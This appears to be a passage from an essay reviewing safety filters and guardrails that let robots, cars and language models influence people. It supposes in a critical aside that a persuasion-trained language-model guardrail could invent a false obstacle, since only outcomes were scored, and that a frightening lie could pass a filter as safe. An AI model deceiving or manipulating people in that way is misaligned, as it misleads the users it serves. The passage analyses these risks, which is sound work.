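The method lets the robot influence a person only when the robot still has a safe backup action. In the earlier simulation, where the robot could take a bottle so that the person would switch to a mug, the robot was on average 0.6 seconds faster than with a version that predicted the person's movements without considering how the robot's plan would affect them. Collision rates were similar. With a simulated person who never switched, the robot collided in only 1.8 per cent of trials. In one trial with this person, the robot briefly tried to influence them, then took a different object instead.

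The robot didn't deceive anyone here, since it really was going for the bottle. But the times measure how quickly the robot reached an object, not how long the person took or whether they minded giving up their first choice. Someone who always has to take the other cup might reasonably feel managed, even if the robot never misleads them.

### Advice from the back seat

The thesis extends the approach to language models, where Pandya says the aim is to learn guardrails that steer people towards safer outcomes. Guardrails filter an AI system's outputs. Most block text that looks harmful, but refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict bad outcomes and replace risky outputs with safer ones. They defined failure as an outcome in the world,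 such as a collision or an over-budget shopping cart.

In one test, the guardrail could affect a simulated car only by advising its driver, which was played by a second language model. One version of the driver took advice normally, and the other took it only if convinced that it was particularly urgent. When the guardrail gave advice only in situations it judged dangerous, the normal driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent and the sceptical driver's from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

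The researchers supplied the correct steering action in the guardrail's prompt, so training could improve only how it worded the advice. Training made it more persuasive. When it advised at every step, it did slightly better than the untrained model with the normal driver (84.9 per cent against 82.4) and much better with the sceptical one (53.3 against 42.9). In one example with the sceptical driver, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters.

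Here the guardrail persuaded the driver for the driver's own good, and its advice was right. But the training score depended only on where the car went. If the guardrail had invented a second obstacle and the driver had steered to safety, the false warning would have scored as well as a true one. Pandya and colleagues do not report that this happened. They restricted the guardrail to words to which the original model assigned high probability, to stop it from producing gibberish, but a probable sentence can still be false. They offer no formal guarantee of safety. Real drivers might also soon learn to ignore an adviser that keeps using capitals.

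### A conversation as a safety problem

Bajcsy and Fisac had proposed a general version of this idea in *Human-AI Safety*. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, so failures can include financial ruin and psychological harm as well as injury. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

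Each message can change the user's beliefs and intentions, which their model includes in the state. Because the AI can't observe these directly, the filter works with *z*, the AI's running representation of the whole interaction:

V(z) = min { g(z), max_a min_u E[V(F(z, a, u, o))] },  with u in Û(z)

Here a is the AI's next message or action, u is the user's response, and o is anything else the AI observes. E averages over the possible observations, and F updates the AI's representation. The margin g is negative when the AI judges that the user may already have come to harm, and Û(z) contains the responses the AI considers possible. The equation for a car and a pedestrian is almost the same, but its actions are steering and braking instead of sentences.

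Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the filter's monitor passes the starting state, the interaction never enters a state that the AI recognises as a failure, whatever the AI's task software proposes. The proof assumes that every human response falls within Û(z) and that the monitor correctly predicts whether its fallback policy would work.

To compute such a filter, engineers would need a model of how each message changes a person's beliefs, and another of what someone with those beliefs might do. They would also need to know what counts as a failure for each user, which could depend on an allergy or a past trauma the user has never mentioned. These things are much harder to find out than a car's braking distance. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate people's responses and to recognise common-sense hazards. But for the foreseeable future they expect only statistical assurances,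 which leave room for rare disasters.

The guarantee also covers only failures that the AI recognises. The theorem would still hold if a chatbot did not notice that a remark had hurt someone.

Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse such methods to build systems that manipulate people. They are cautiously optimistic, partly because the filter accounts for every plausible response without estimating which are likely, which makes its predictions harder to exploit. This is only partly reassuring, because a frightening lie could make every dangerous response implausible, and the filter would then rate the lie as safe unless being deceived counted as a failure. The framework would allow designers to count deception as a failure, but the AI would then have to detect when the user believed something false.

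### Safety modulo fault

All these guarantees depend on people acting within certain limits, which raises the question of who is responsible when they don't. Inala and colleagues call their guarantee "safety modulo fault", meaning that the robot avoids accidents with anyone who satisfies the designers' assumptions about backup and evasive actions and who values avoiding a crash above everything else. In the experiments, a person's evasive action meant braking at least half as hard as the robot would.

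"Fault" in the name means only that the guarantee doesn't cover accidents outside these limits. The paper explicitly rejects the idea that the person is to blame for them. The designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy.

The filter prevented every collision with simulated drivers, but some collisions occurred when 18 real people controlled the other car. With these people, a hand-built controller that drove more slowly was somewhat safer. The researchers had told them to put safety first but to try to reach their goal before the robot. They had also tuned the filter to be as aggressive as it could be without hitting the simulated drivers. If the model of the cars' motion was right, at least some of the real drivers must have acted outside the filter's assumptions. It would be odd to blame the drivers for this, and the researchers suggest more conservative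 settings.

### Who carries the burden

A belief constraint could make the car responsible for more of what goes wrong. The pedestrian in the crosswalk example is at fault under an ordinary rule about sensible behaviour for stepping in front of a moving car, but under a belief constraint the car has already broken a rule by slowing in a way that made the step likely. This seems fairer, because a company can change how thousands of cars slow down with one software update, but nobody can retrain every pedestrian. The software would also record its estimates of what people believed, so investigators could check whether the car drove on despite estimating that someone had probably misread it. Crash reports today almost never reveal this.

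The argument against relying on beliefs is that it benefits the passengers at the pedestrian's risk. A filter that relies on what a pedestrian believes could let the car pass them at the kerb at 10 metres per second, where a worst-case filter would limit it to 6. The passengers would save time, but the pedestrian could be hurt if the estimate of their beliefs is wrong. The pedestrian is also protected only if they act as the observer model expects, by looking at the car, hesitating visibly and drawing the usual conclusions from its motion. A blind person or a small child may do none of this. After a crash, the company could produce a log showing that its software had estimated a 93 per cent probability that the pedestrian knew the car was coming, and argue that the pedestrian had fair warning.

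I think the answer depends on whether designers add the constraint to a worst-case filter or use it to relax one. An added constraint, such as the speed limit based on startle, can only rule out more of the car's actions, and it takes some of the burden off pedestrians. If designers instead use beliefs to shrink the set of human actions that the car guards against, they move some of the burden onto pedestrians. Companies have more reason to want this second use, because it produced most of the time saved in the simulations. The reasoning of Inala and colleagues should then apply to beliefs too: a pedestrian who doesn't fit the observer model has done nothing wrong, and the people who chose the model are responsible for the mismatch.
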